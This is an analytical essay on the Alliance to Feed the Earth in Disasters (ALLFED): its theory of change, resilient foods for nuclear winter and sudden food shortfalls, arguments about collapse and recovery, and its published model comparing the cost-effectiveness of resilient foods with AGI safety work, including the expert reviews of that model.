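# ALLFED's theory of change and its place among existential risk priorities

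## What ALLFED does and why it plans for survival as well as prevention

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a nonprofit that works out how to feed people after a catastrophe has ruined harvests or broken supply lines across much of the world. It studies foods that could replace lost crops and tries to get governments and companies ready to produce them. It is also part of a wider effort against existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many people in that effort are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. ALLFED argues to them that some disasters may happen despite every attempt at prevention, and that feeding the survivors would make civilization less likely to collapse permanently.

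### Origins

David Denkenberger, the engineer who co-founded ALLFED, traces the idea to a paper on fungi and sustainability that he read in 2011. He told the story in a podcast interview, *We could feed all eight billion people through a nuclear winter* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The paper's premise was that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs left a dark world full of dead trees, where mushrooms could thrive. It concluded that mushrooms might rule the world again once humans went extinct. Denkenberger wondered why people shouldn't eat the mushrooms and survive.

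He then looked for other ways to turn dead plants, and even fossil fuels, into food, and wrote the book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* with Joshua Pearce. Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017. It remains small. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that includes many volunteers and is spread over 28 countries, and says that a drop in funding that year forced ALLFED to halve its budget and cut staff.

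### Three kinds of disaster

ALLFED's *2025–2026 Organizational Strategy* counts a loss of 5% or more of the world's calories, or of people's access to them, as a catastrophic food failure. The disasters that could cause such a loss fall into three groups, and each group leaves different ways to produce food.

A sunlight-reduction catastrophe blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide for years. A very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid could cause one. So could a nuclear war, if burning cities sent enough smoke into the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for a decade. Denkenberger told Wiblin that an asteroid blocks the sun roughly once every 10 million to 100 million years and a volcano once every 100,000 to a million. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could greatly mitigate global famine*, a set of slides for ALLFED (Grilo, 2023), gives much higher odds, including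 one in six by 2100 for a large eruption, but its thresholds include smaller events.

Nuclear war is the more pressing worry. Grilo's slides give a 13% chance of a global nuclear war by 2070. Denkenberger estimated a 20% chance that a full-scale war would prevent today's crops from growing where they do now. His estimate is lower than many analysts' because he allowed for wars aimed at weapons or industry, which would burn fewer city centres.

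A 10% food shortfall is a sudden loss of roughly a tenth of world food production, and Denkenberger gives a range of 3% to 30%. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan, a crop disease, or droughts and floods on several continents in the same year could cause one. He cited a UK government study that put the risk from such extreme weather at about 1% a year, rising with climate change to something like 80% over the century. The world could in principle absorb a 10% loss by feeding less grain to animals, but he doubts it would. He thinks people in rich countries would keep buying meat, and food prices could rise enough to starve hundreds of millions.

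The third group is infrastructure loss, a global or near-global loss of electricity and the industry that depends on it. Possible causes include cyberattacks, solar storms, the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and a pandemic so severe that power workers stay at home. Crops still get sunlight, but tractors and delivery trucks run out of fuel. A large nuclear war could cause both infrastructure loss in the countries it hit and a nuclear winter worldwide.

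### Resilient foods and the case against relying on stockpiles

Resilient foods are foods that people could produce at scale when normal farming fails. Older papers call them "alternative" or "alternate" foods. ALLFED's *Resilient food solutions* sorts its proposals into four categories: conserving existing food, using land differently (moving cold-tolerant crops, building greenhouses), farming in water (mainly seaweed), and making food without agriculture.

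Food without agriculture is the least familiar of these. Wood, leaves and natural gas hold enormous amounts of chemical energy, but people cannot digest them, so they must first be converted into food. Some biofuel plants already use enzymes to break corn stalks into sugar before turning the sugar into ethanol, and in an emergency people could eat the sugar. Certain bacteria grow on natural gas and are rich in protein. Denkenberger compares refitting factories for this purpose to American carmakers' switch to making aircraft in the Second World War.

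None of these foods would be enough on its own. By his estimate, growing enough mushrooms indoors to feed everyone would take about a third of the world's building space, and cattle breed too slowly to make up the shortfall. The factory foods also need working factories. After an infrastructure loss, ALLFED would use simpler methods, such as heating wood to make a gas that can run farm vehicles.

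The world keeps only a few months' supply of food, and storing enough to feed seven billion people for five years would cost many trillions of dollars and take a long time. A 160-litre drum of dry food feeds one person for a year, and Denkenberger calculates that the drums needed would reach to the moon and back 40 times. Filling them quickly would raise food prices now, and he expects that millions more people would die of malnutrition as a result.

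This is a strong objection to relying on storage alone to cover years without harvests, but a much weaker one to modest reserves. A 10% shortfall lasting a year comes to about five weeks of the world's food, one-fiftieth of the five-year store. ALLFED counts storage among the useful measures. In its model of a severe nuclear winter, as Grilo presented it, major famine remains after countries trade and divert animal feed and biofuel crops to people. Adding stored food and the early slaughter of livestock helps, but not enough. Famine shrinks greatly only when resilient foods are added, and even that result assumes that countries cooperate and that people can generally afford what the new farms and factories produce.

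### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organization's account of how its activities lead to the results it wants. ALLFED's diagram for 2023–2024, *Theory of Change for the threat of Global Catastrophic Food Failure (GCFF)*, has a "sphere of activity" for ALLFED's own work, a "sphere of influence" for the outcomes it hopes to bring about, and a "sphere of interest" for its final goals.

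ALLFED's theory of change begins with research into what global catastrophes would do to food supplies. Staff turn the research into reports, publicize it, and take it to officials, investors and companies. ALLFED controls these steps but not how people react, and the next step requires people in government and industry to become advocates for the idea.

Once advocates are in place, ALLFED hopes to see pilot schemes, investment in resilient foods, emergency protocols and national plans. Governments and firms make most of these decisions. ALLFED can build small pilot machines itself if it has the money, but a factory that could feed a city needs a much larger backer. ALLFED (2023) sought $160,000 to $250,000 for technology pilots such as extruders, rope twisters and small-scale plants.

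The diagram ends in two goals, preparedness and response. Preparedness means that industry has run its pilots, investors have put money in, and governments have built resilience into policy and the food system. Response means that national and international plans are ready, along with the capacity to carry them out. ALLFED would also advise decision-makers after a disaster. It can build its ability to advise, but it could not control whether governments listen or keep trading with one another.

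ALLFED's research has produced the most results so far. ALLFED (2024) counted fifteen papers for the year, and JuanGarcia and colleagues list sixteen for 2025, four of them already peer reviewed. Some of the findings run counter to ALLFED's own concerns, which is a good sign about the research. One 2024 paper found that foraging for earthworms would do little against famine. Another concluded that a severe solar storm might cut off electricity for up to 1% of people in Europe and North America, and that a global catastrophe from solar storms was very unlikely.

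ALLFED's contacts with governments have also multiplied. In 2024 it gave the UK government expert advice on supply chains, sent a briefing to the Swedish presidency of the Nordic Council, and ran a workshop for Argentina's agricultural risk specialists. In 2025 it approached the Brazilian government for the first time and took part in the United Nations' main forum on disaster risk. It also completed a study for Singapore's food security agency on how global food shocks up to 2040 could affect the country's import costs. The Singapore study is probably the closest of these to actual planning, because a government body received it and it covered that country's own exposure, but it is still only an input to a plan.

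Beyond that point, ALLFED has few documented results. It wrote what it calls the first blueprint for keeping vital industries running in an extreme pandemic, but a blueprint has no effect until a government or an industry adopts it. In late 2025 it began campaigning for a mechanism that would automatically pause US biofuel production in a global food shock, freeing the crops for people to eat. An Australian project collected 14 letters of support from government departments, farmers and others, but did not win its grant. The hardware consists of prototypes: a bicycle-powered wood chipper, and an electric oven that researchers converted into a wood stove producing 5.4 kilowatts of useful heat.

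ALLFED doesn't name, in either annual report, any government that has adopted a national plan for resilient foods or any company that has built the capacity to make them in an emergency. Staff member JuanGarcia (2025) wrote in *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* that ALLFED had scoped out the technology but that "policy and economic pathways still need to be developed". Some influence may be invisible, since a briefing can shape a plan years later without anyone crediting it. ALLFED set a goal of measuring its impact better in 2025–2026.

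### Three layers of defence

Preventing a nuclear war would be better than feeding its survivors, and Denkenberger grants that resilient foods do nothing about blast and fire. The reason to work on survival as well comes from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which ALLFED uses in its presentations. It starts from the observation that most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone, because humanity has three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming a severe global catastrophe, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover if it does become one.

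A risk has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The same formula works for existential catastrophe if e also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

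Suppose a risk has a 10% chance of starting, a 50% chance of then going global, and a 20% chance of then proving final. The chance of all three happening is 10% × 50% × 20% = 1%. Halving any one factor lowers this to 0.5%, but the effect of cutting five percentage points depends on the factor. Cutting them from the 10% lowers the total to 0.5%, from the 20% to 0.75%, and from the 50% to 0.9%. That is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tell planners to ask how many times they could halve each factor.

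ALLFED's work belongs to more than one layer. Getting food to people quickly during a 10% food shortfall could keep the shortfall from becoming a global catastrophe, which lowers g. After a nuclear winter has set in, the same preparations mostly lower e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the boundaries between layers are not crisp, and they give securing food production as an example of resilience against an asteroid.

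The formula makes a halving equally valuable in any layer, but it leaves out what each halving costs, so it doesn't show that each layer should get a third of the money. Suppose that halving c in the invented example would cost $10 billion and halving e would cost $100 million. The first $100 million should then go to resilience, or to prevention if the costs were reversed. A layer that almost never holds may not be worth funding at all. Once a large asteroid has struck, for example, g is close to 100% and there may be little anyone can do to lower it.

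The paper does recommend significant spending on all three layers in most cases, because returns diminish. Once the cheap improvements in one layer run out, the next dollar does more good in another. A small budget may be gone before that happens, so the authors say spreading the money tends to be best only when there is a lot of it. They leave aside how to divide money between different risks, and how work on one layer might affect another. The second omission matters for ALLFED because a food backup could conceivably weaken the pressure to cut nuclear arsenals, though Denkenberger thinks the chance of that is fairly low.

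The size of e matters too. If e were 0.1% in the invented example instead of 20%, the total risk would fall from 1% to 0.005%, and halving e would then achieve very little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider how likely a collapse of civilization is to be permanent an open and important question. If the chance is high, they write, the resilience layer may be particularly important to reinforce. If even enormous destruction barely changes the odds of eventual extinction, they would focus on risks that can get past resilience in some other way.

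## How famine could lead to lasting collapse

ALLFED's argument about lasting collapse involves several uncertain steps. A war or an eruption would have to ruin harvests, the lost harvests would have to cause a famine, the famine would have to break up trade and government, and the resulting collapse would have to be permanent. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Scientists can model how smoke dims the sun, but no one has observed a global civilization collapse or try to recover.

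### From war to failed harvests

Denkenberger's estimate of a 20% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would ruin agriculture combines several uncertain quantities, which he listed for Wiblin and Harris in 2018: how many weapons explode, which cities they hit, how much of each city burns, how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, how much sunlight it blocks, and what that does to crops. He put the resulting uncertainty at two or three orders of magnitude. He said analysts at the time were split between those who expected a nuclear winter after any full-scale war and those who expected none.

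Much of the dispute concerns how high the smoke would rise, because rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere. But Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official, called a large nuclear exchange "a near species-ending event" in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of earlier podcast interviews, and said that defence officials generally accept nuclear winter. He added that the conclusions go back to the 1980s and that governments had funded little new research in recent years. The officials' agreement is therefore weak evidence, because it rests mostly on the same old studies.

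More recent climate modelling shows more clearly what would happen if the smoke did get high enough. In *David Denkenberger on using paper mills and seaweed to feed everyone* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Denkenberger described a severe case in which about 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by 8°C within a year and let through about 40% of normal sunlight. That calculation assumes the soot is already high in the atmosphere, so it doesn't show how much soot a war would produce.

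Some farming would survive even this. The oceans cool slowly, so farmers would have time to harvest part of what they had already planted. Farming of potatoes, canola, sugar beet, wheat and barley could then move to the tropics. Denkenberger made a preliminary estimate that outdoor crops could supply about half of what people need to eat. The world normally grows two or three times what people need, so output would still fall by at least three quarters.

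A very large eruption would probably be easier to survive than a nuclear winter. Volcanic particles are whiter than soot, so the sun heats them less and they fall out sooner, perhaps within a couple of years. An eruption also leaves no enemy to blame, which should make cooperation easier.

### How many people would survive

In 2018 Denkenberger estimated that only about 10% of people would survive a sun-blocking catastrophe on stored food. If governments learned about resilient foods in time, he estimated that about 30% would survive. With research and plans to convert factories and keep trade going as well, survival could reach 60% to 80%.

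All of these figures depend on continued trade. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) explain that the lowest one assumes the world has about half a year of stored food, the sun stays blocked for five years, and everyone buys food at a single world price, with no charity, migration or further war. Charity would raise the number of survivors, while war or export bans would lower it.

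The assumption that people would have only stored food to eat now looks too pessimistic. Farmers would try to plant something, and by Denkenberger's own 2021 estimate they could grow a good deal. But tropical farmers would need seed, fertilizer and training from countries that could no longer grow much themselves. Britain, for instance, has plenty of seed potatoes, but it would have to send them abroad and trust another country to send back more food than Britain had given away.

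Wiblin asked in 2021 how far anyone should trust a model of an economy so unlike today's. Denkenberger agreed this was a concern and described the model as relatively simple. It tracked calories, protein and fat, and it had a single construction budget, so factories making sugar from wood competed for funds with factories growing protein on natural gas. His team knew roughly what the foods would cost to make but had not finished working out what people would have to pay for them. Prices matter a lot because people can starve when food is available but they cannot afford it.

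Denkenberger's team calculated that seaweed could supply 160% of the world's calories in under a year if factories made 300 times as much rope to grow it on. However, seaweed contains so much iodine that people could perhaps get only a quarter of their calories from it. After 2018, Denkenberger became more hopeful about crops. He became less hopeful about fish because later work suggested that a cooling ocean would bring up fewer nutrients than he had first expected. He wants pilot projects to test how fast production could grow.

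### Would people work it out anyway?

Wiblin doubted that a few dozen people preparing beforehand would add much, since hundreds of millions would be thinking about how to find food after a disaster. Denkenberger conceded that survivors might find ALLFED's papers online or invent the same methods themselves, but he pointed to the siege of Leningrad, where many people starved although the city was cut off for years.

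He also replied that leaders who believed most people were going to die might choose war before anyone told them otherwise. He added that testing crops takes months however many people work on it, and that more people would die with each delay. A charismatic advocate might also win support for a bad idea, such as growing food under electric lights. Denkenberger calculated that using all the world's electricity to grow the most efficient algae this way would feed about 5% of people.

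These replies make a good case for slow experiments and for emergency plans that officials already know about, but a weaker one for publishing more of what people could quickly rediscover. In 2018 Wiblin noted that ALLFED had not yet done the experiments with long lead times, and Denkenberger agreed.

Public trust would also take time to build. Participants at a workshop Denkenberger ran in 2016 thought people would expect any government to say it had a plan, and that many would not believe it unless the government could point to earlier work. When Wiblin asked whether spreading the message would prevent a breakdown of law and security, Denkenberger said he was "not very confident".

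### From famine to collapse

Denkenberger and colleagues define collapse as involving a focus on the short term, widespread conflict, and the loss of long-distance trade and government. Denkenberger fears a "lifeboat ethic", in which each country tries to make sure its own people are among the few who survive. A country might then ban exports or seize a neighbour's food, and others would do the same. If trade in fuel, minerals and machine parts also stopped, even countries with enough farmland would struggle.

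The food crisis of 2007–08 is his main evidence that trade is fragile. World production fell short by less than 1%, but exporting countries banned exports and the price of rice tripled or quadrupled. The climate writer Mark Lynas, in the compilation by 80,000 Hours, agrees that exporters closed their borders but blames the price spikes more on oil. Either way, countries hoarded food in a crisis far milder than a nuclear winter. The trading system recovered, so the episode is better evidence that a food crisis leads to hoarding than that it leads to collapse.

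Countries trade only a small share of the grain they grow, so Lynas argues that a modest fall in harvests could wipe out exports and leave importing countries without food. He expects that millions of people would then move and that other countries would respond with walls and closed borders, as Europe did during the Syrian refugee crisis. He thinks the political damage would spread even to countries that still had enough to eat.

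An interviewer pressed Lynas for the odds that global warming would cause a full-scale collapse of society, perhaps through famine. He said 10% at 2°C of warming, 30% to 40% at 3°C and 60% at 4°C. He was answering on the spot and offered no model behind the numbers. His estimates are also for slow warming, which gives people decades to adapt rather than the months they would have in a nuclear winter.

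Wiblin was more hopeful. Most people in modern economies don't work in farming, so a tenfold rise in food prices would draw much more labour and money into producing food. He also noted that the Soviet Union lost about 15% of its people in the Second World War and kept functioning. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point about the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse of civilization.

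Denkenberger replied that a 10% global loss would be much worse in some places, and that the real danger was hunger escalating into nuclear war. The precedents of the Soviet Union and medieval Europe show that a high death toll alone need not destroy a society. But neither faced a worldwide food shortage among nuclear powers, so they give little reassurance about that danger.

The two men also disagreed about refuges. A listener had suggested that Australia, New Zealand and Chile might keep farming through a nuclear winter, but Denkenberger thinks hungry people with ships could overwhelm such places. He argued that everyone would die if survivors shared one year's food equally and the sun stayed blocked for five years. Wiblin answered that where food production continues, the population can fall only to the number that the food can support. Wiblin's argument seems stronger, because crops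 grow throughout a severe nuclear winter in Denkenberger's own modelling. Invaders could still destroy farms, eat the seed or deplete the fisheries, but all of that would have to happen everywhere for nobody to survive.

### Would the survivors recover?

Whether a collapse would last depends on what the survivors have lost. Denkenberger distinguishes industrial civilization from civilization in the anthropologists' sense, meaning cooperation beyond one's own clan. Losing that cooperation is less likely than losing industry but much worse, because foraging might support only a few million people.

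Ord also defines collapse as a world with no civilization at all, and he finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could cause it. He would count such a collapse as an existential catastrophe if the survivors were then more likely to die out than to rebuild. He says some people give recovery a 99.9% chance and others give it 10%. He doubts the 10% figure because civilization has arisen independently more than five times.

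That record is good evidence that foragers would eventually build cities again, but it is a poor guide to whether they would industrialize, since there has been only one Industrial Revolution. However, survivors would start with far more than their ancestors had. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, describes a "grace period" in which they could live on leftover food, fuel and equipment. If 99% of people died suddenly, the remaining food could last for years. Disasters also strike unevenly, so some regions might keep their institutions almost intact.

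The population would recover quickly by historical standards. Rodriguez calculates that after a 90% loss, it would return to today's level in about a century if it grew at the peak rate of the 1960s, about 2.2% a year. At the roughly 1% typical of farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Even after a 99.999% loss, recovery at 1% a year would take only about 1,200 years. These calculations assume steady growth, which further wars could interrupt. A large population could also still lack the skills to run an industrial economy, and Rodriguez accepts that a few hundred thousand survivors might not preserve them all.

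Denkenberger and colleagues give several reasons why recovery might fail. Earlier generations have used up the fossil fuels and minerals that were easiest to reach. The stable climate of the last 10,000 years, in which farming developed, might not return. The trauma of the catastrophe, and the kind of people who survived it, might leave later generations less trusting or less intelligent. If civilization did not recover for long enough, an asteroid or a volcanic eruption could kill the remaining people.

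Fuel is probably the strongest of these reasons, because coal and oil replenish too slowly to be useful. Scrap metal from abandoned cars and buildings would make up for some of the lost ore. Denkenberger cites Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a book on rebuilding civilization, and his article on doing so without fossil fuels, and concludes that recovery would be harder but still possible. Dartnell stresses that a little knowledge, such as that germs cause disease and how to make glass for a microscope, could spare survivors centuries of error. He made glass from sand, seashells and soda ash over a weekend. He proposes libraries around the world to guide survivors.

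The claim about trust is much more speculative. Athena Aktipis, who studies cooperation, says that people in nearly a dozen small-scale societies help neighbours in need without expecting repayment. Those societies deal with local hardship, so we cannot infer from them how people would treat strangers in a global famine, but they suggest that people are often generous in hard times. Denkenberger is "fairly optimistic" about recovery but is concerned that it isn't certain.

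### Worse futures without permanent collapse

Denkenberger at first considered only one route to long-term harm, a collapse with no recovery. After feedback, he added routes in which civilization survives or rebuilds but ends up worse. A traumatized world might be more vulnerable to later catastrophes, such as a global totalitarian state. It might also pass on harsher values to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual tasks, and a sufficiently powerful AGI could make those values permanent.

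Christian Ruhl, a grantmaker who works on nuclear risk, shares part of this worry. He thinks totalitarian systems might be more likely to survive a nuclear war, and he imagines several authoritarian states racing to build AI afterwards. He recommends that governments write emergency plans that return power to elected institutions. He says President Eisenhower's plan would instead have given control of the United States to a handful of friends.

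These additions make ALLFED's case less dependent on a failed recovery, but they are harder to test. Resilient foods would help only if preventing hunger left the survivors with better politics and values than they would have had after a famine. That is plausible, since starving countries are more likely to fight, but preventing hunger could also help a dictatorship last longer.

An intervention can therefore save many lives while doing little to protect the long-term future. Suppose a famine killed a billion people and the world then rebuilt within two centuries, with institutions as good as today's. Resilient foods that prevented the famine would have saved a billion lives but added little to far-future potential, the value that humanity could still achieve. Denkenberger says the long-term future is his main motivation and believes that saving lives and keeping civilization going are very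 strongly correlated.

Preparation changes the long-term outcome only if the disaster is bad enough to threaten recovery but mild enough for the plans to remain usable, and Wiblin thought that range might be narrow. Denkenberger answered that a war between the United States and Russia might destroy about 20% of the world's industry, which would leave most factories able to make food. This is a good reason to expect the plans to be usable, but weaker evidence that civilization would be lost for good without them. He relies on the fear of further conflict to support that second claim.

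### Could a food backup make war more likely?

This analysis is based on a fixed chance of war, but a food backup might raise that chance by making nuclear war seem less terrible and weakening the case for disarmament. This problem is known as moral hazard. Denkenberger told Wiblin and Harris that Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan had cited nuclear winter research as a reason to cut their arsenals. Critics reply that the Soviet Union cut its arsenal mainly because it was going bankrupt.

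The 2022 paper turns this history into a number. Nuclear winter research raised the expected death toll from hundreds of millions to billions, which Denkenberger and colleagues count as an increase of about 1,000%. Arsenals shrank by about 20% while the Cold War was still going on. The weapons that countries gave up would have hit less crowded places, so the authors put the fall in potential damage at only 10%. Dividing one change by the other gives an elasticity:

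10% ÷ 1,000% = 0.01

The authors conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient foods. Denkenberger's version of their cost-effectiveness model uses an average of 4% to allow for error. Co-author Anders Sandberg's version uses 0.4% because of the Soviet bankruptcy.

The estimate rests on a single episode, and the percentages change when it is reversed. Reversing a tenfold rise in expected deaths means a 90% fall, for which an elasticity of 0.01 implies less than 1% more damage. Reversing the arms cuts would raise potential damage from 90 to 100, an increase of 11%. Even an 11% rise would not outweigh a backup that prevented 90% of famine deaths, since the remaining 10% would grow only to about 11%. But people in the countries under attack would be worse off, because resilient foods cannot protect them from larger arsenals.

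The calculation also leaves out the chance that leaders start a war. Wiblin reasoned that if a backup made nuclear war half as bad, war would have to become more than twice as likely for the backup to do net harm. He and Denkenberger both thought such an increase very unlikely, since the leaders involved would expect to die in the attack anyway. Ruhl argues that decision-makers rarely think about nuclear winter and would respond in much the same way to one billion deaths as to two billion. He would bet that a war game would support his view, but this is still a prediction. Gorbachev and Reagan's statements suggest that some leaders do consider the wider death toll, at least when they have time to negotiate over their arsenals.

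## ALLFED's cost-effectiveness comparison with AI safety

The allowance for moral hazard is a small part of a model that Denkenberger and colleagues built to compare resilient foods with AGI safety, meaning work to keep AGI from causing a catastrophe. They chose AGI safety because people who work on existential risk generally treat it as a top priority. They reasoned that resilient foods could be the highest priority if they did more good per dollar than AGI safety.

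### The two calculations

Both halves of the model measure how much far-future potential a dollar protects. The authors treat that potential as 100% and don't try to say how large it is. For food, the calculation is:

yearly chance of disaster × years the preparation stays useful × share of potential lost × share of that loss averted ÷ cost

The authors ran it with two sets of inputs. The survey model combines Denkenberger's estimates with answers from a survey of researchers, while the Sandberg model uses Anders Sandberg's own estimates. Sandberg's inputs give an average chance of about 0.5% a year for a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. He expects preparations to stay useful for about 75 years, roughly the time industry takes to replace its plants. He thinks such a war would cost humanity 7% of its potential, and that $40 million of planning and research would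 avert a fifth of that loss:

0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20% ÷ $40 million ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar

In other words, the $40 million would protect about 0.5% of far-future potential.

For AGI safety, the calculation is:

AI risk × share of that risk averted per researcher ÷ cost per researcher

The comparison uses a weighted average of two estimates of AI risk. The first multiplies the total existential risk over the next century (16%) by AGI's share of it (26%), which gives about 4.2%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. The first gets two-thirds of the weight, so the average is about 5.4%.

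They then supposed that 500 people would be working on AGI safety by the time anyone built dangerous systems, and that doubling this work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher would achieve about 1.4 times the average of the added 500. Each person who joins now would also draw in others, for a total of 2.3 researchers. A researcher's career costs $6 million:

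5.4% × (3% ÷ 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per dollar

At that rate, protecting 0.5% of far-future potential would take about $3 billion of extra AGI safety work, 75 times as much money as it would through work on food. Much of this gap comes from the assumption that doubling AGI safety work averts only 3% of bad outcomes. If it averted 30%, the ratio would fall to 7.5.

These single values do not reproduce the published ratios, which compare the mean results of 32,000 random draws from a range for each input. A few extreme draws can change a mean substantially. The published ratio for the average dollar in the Sandberg model is 10 rather than 75, probably because the number of AGI safety researchers ranges so widely. When the draw is very low, one more researcher appears to achieve a great deal, which raises the mean for AGI safety.

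### The published results

The paper compares spending on food with the next dollar for AGI safety after that field has received $3 billion. It reports three ratios because the marginal cost-effectiveness of food, the good done by the next dollar, falls as spending grows.

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey model: ratio to AGI safety | Survey model: confidence that food is better | Sandberg model: ratio to AGI safety | Sandberg model: confidence that food is better |
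|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next dollar in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

The preprint's abstract gives confidence figures of 86% to 99%, which Denkenberger and colleagues corrected in the published abstract. Both models use the same row labels, although Sandberg's programme costs only about $40 million. His ratios are lower, but his confidence is higher because he used narrower ranges. The survey model's mean depends more on a small chance that food preparation is extremely cost-effective.

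The very high ratios for the next dollar depend on assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent. People had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods for catastrophes, so the next dollar looked extremely valuable. By the same formula, the ratio of 400 would fall to 40 once total spending had grown tenfold.

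The confidence figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs. The authors say they are also very uncertain about the model itself and about whether anyone can predict effects on the distant future, which significantly reduces their overall confidence.

### Why the two models agree

The survey behind the first model went to 32 researchers, and only eight replied. Four respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and two of the eight had co-written the paper. The paper acknowledges that ALLFED's members probably overestimated both the harm of nuclear war and the value of resilient foods. It also notes that asking for a "percent mitigation" presumes some mitigation.

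The respondents were far more pessimistic than Sandberg about what a disaster would do to the long-term future:

| Average input | Survey model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost to nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost to a 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of war loss averted | 30% | 20% |
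| Share of shortfall loss averted | 30% | 30% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

The 42% is also unstable. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018), a forerunner of the paper, reported an average of 17% from seven respondents. One more reply cannot explain the rise, because even an answer of 100% would bring the average to only about 27%. The average loss from a 10% shortfall also rose, from 5% to 13%. The 2018 ratios were 3 for the 100 millionth dollar, 15 on average and 300 for the next dollar.

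The difference over 10% shortfalls matters most. With the survey model's average inputs, the food formula gives 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar for shortfalls and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for nuclear war, so the milder disaster accounts for more than half of the value, compared with only about 1% in the Sandberg model.

By a rough calculation, using Sandberg's 7% and 0.03% in the survey model, with its other inputs unchanged, would make resilient foods worth about one-fifteenth as much. The three ratios would fall to roughly 0.4, 1.3 and 27. The next dollar spent on resilient foods would still be far more cost-effective than one spent on AGI safety, but the 100 millionth would be less so. Sandberg's own results still favour resilient foods because he thinks the preparation would last nearly four times as long and cost half as much as in the survey model. Because the two models use such different inputs, their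 similar ratios are weaker confirmation than they appear.

Denkenberger and colleagues call their conclusion robust because reversing it required making three inputs pessimistic at once in the survey model, and five in the Sandberg model. The three survey inputs were a 0.0048% yearly chance of nuclear war, a 0.005% loss of potential from a 10% shortfall, and only 3% of the war loss averted. But they tested only the ratio for the next dollar, which is the most favourable to food, and did not change the AGI safety inputs. The test supports starting work on resilient foods much more strongly than it supports spending the full $100 million.

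One input, the yearly chance of nuclear war, did improve after criticism. The 2018 version allowed for values as high as 7%. A commenter pointed out that this would mean a war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with decades of peace between the nuclear powers. The 2022 paper took those decades into account, and the top of the survey model's range fell to 2%. That model leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China, so its estimate may now be too low.

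### The cost of saving a life

ALLFED has a separate argument that does not depend on the distant future. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, estimated that a 10% loss of agriculture could kill about 500 million people. The 2022 paper uses that study's estimate that preparing for such shortfalls alone would cost $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved, where each life is weighted by the probability of saving it.

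The 2022 paper estimates that AGI safety work costs $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved, assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people. It also cites estimates of $900 to $7,000 for health programmes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The paper concludes that ordinary humanitarian donors could fund resilient foods without accepting longtermism.

This argument is easier to defend than the long-term comparison because it doesn't require estimating how a famine would change the far future. The top of the range is still 2,000 times the bottom. The costs cover preparation but not the food itself. The paper's defense is that people would spend even more on food if they had only stored supplies to compete for.

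### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three expert reviews of the 2022 paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it an overall score of 40 out of 100, Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65. Bates's score deserves particular weight because cost-effectiveness is the paper's subject. Hanea had never worked on catastrophic risk, and Janzwood declined to rate the methods and disclosed a friendship with Sandberg. All three rated the paper highly for its relevance to global priorities.

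Bates's main objection was that the paper compared food with AGI safety instead of with doing nothing. A mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a very poor case for AGI safety, and the ratio would not show whether both programmes did harm. Bates also argued that doing nothing might turn out better than the paper assumes, because if resilient foods would be cheap enough to help poor people in a 10% shortfall, companies could make large profits from them and might develop them anyway. The paper's partial answer is that firms already making protein from gas or sugar from plant fibre are not planning for global catastrophes.

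Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* that the paper does include absolute values, and that they would have used the "last dollar" figure of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of longtermist work, if it had been available. The last dollar is the least effective spending the funder expects to support. *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* gives its cost-effectiveness as $200 trillion per world saved, or a reduction in existential risk of 0.05 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars.

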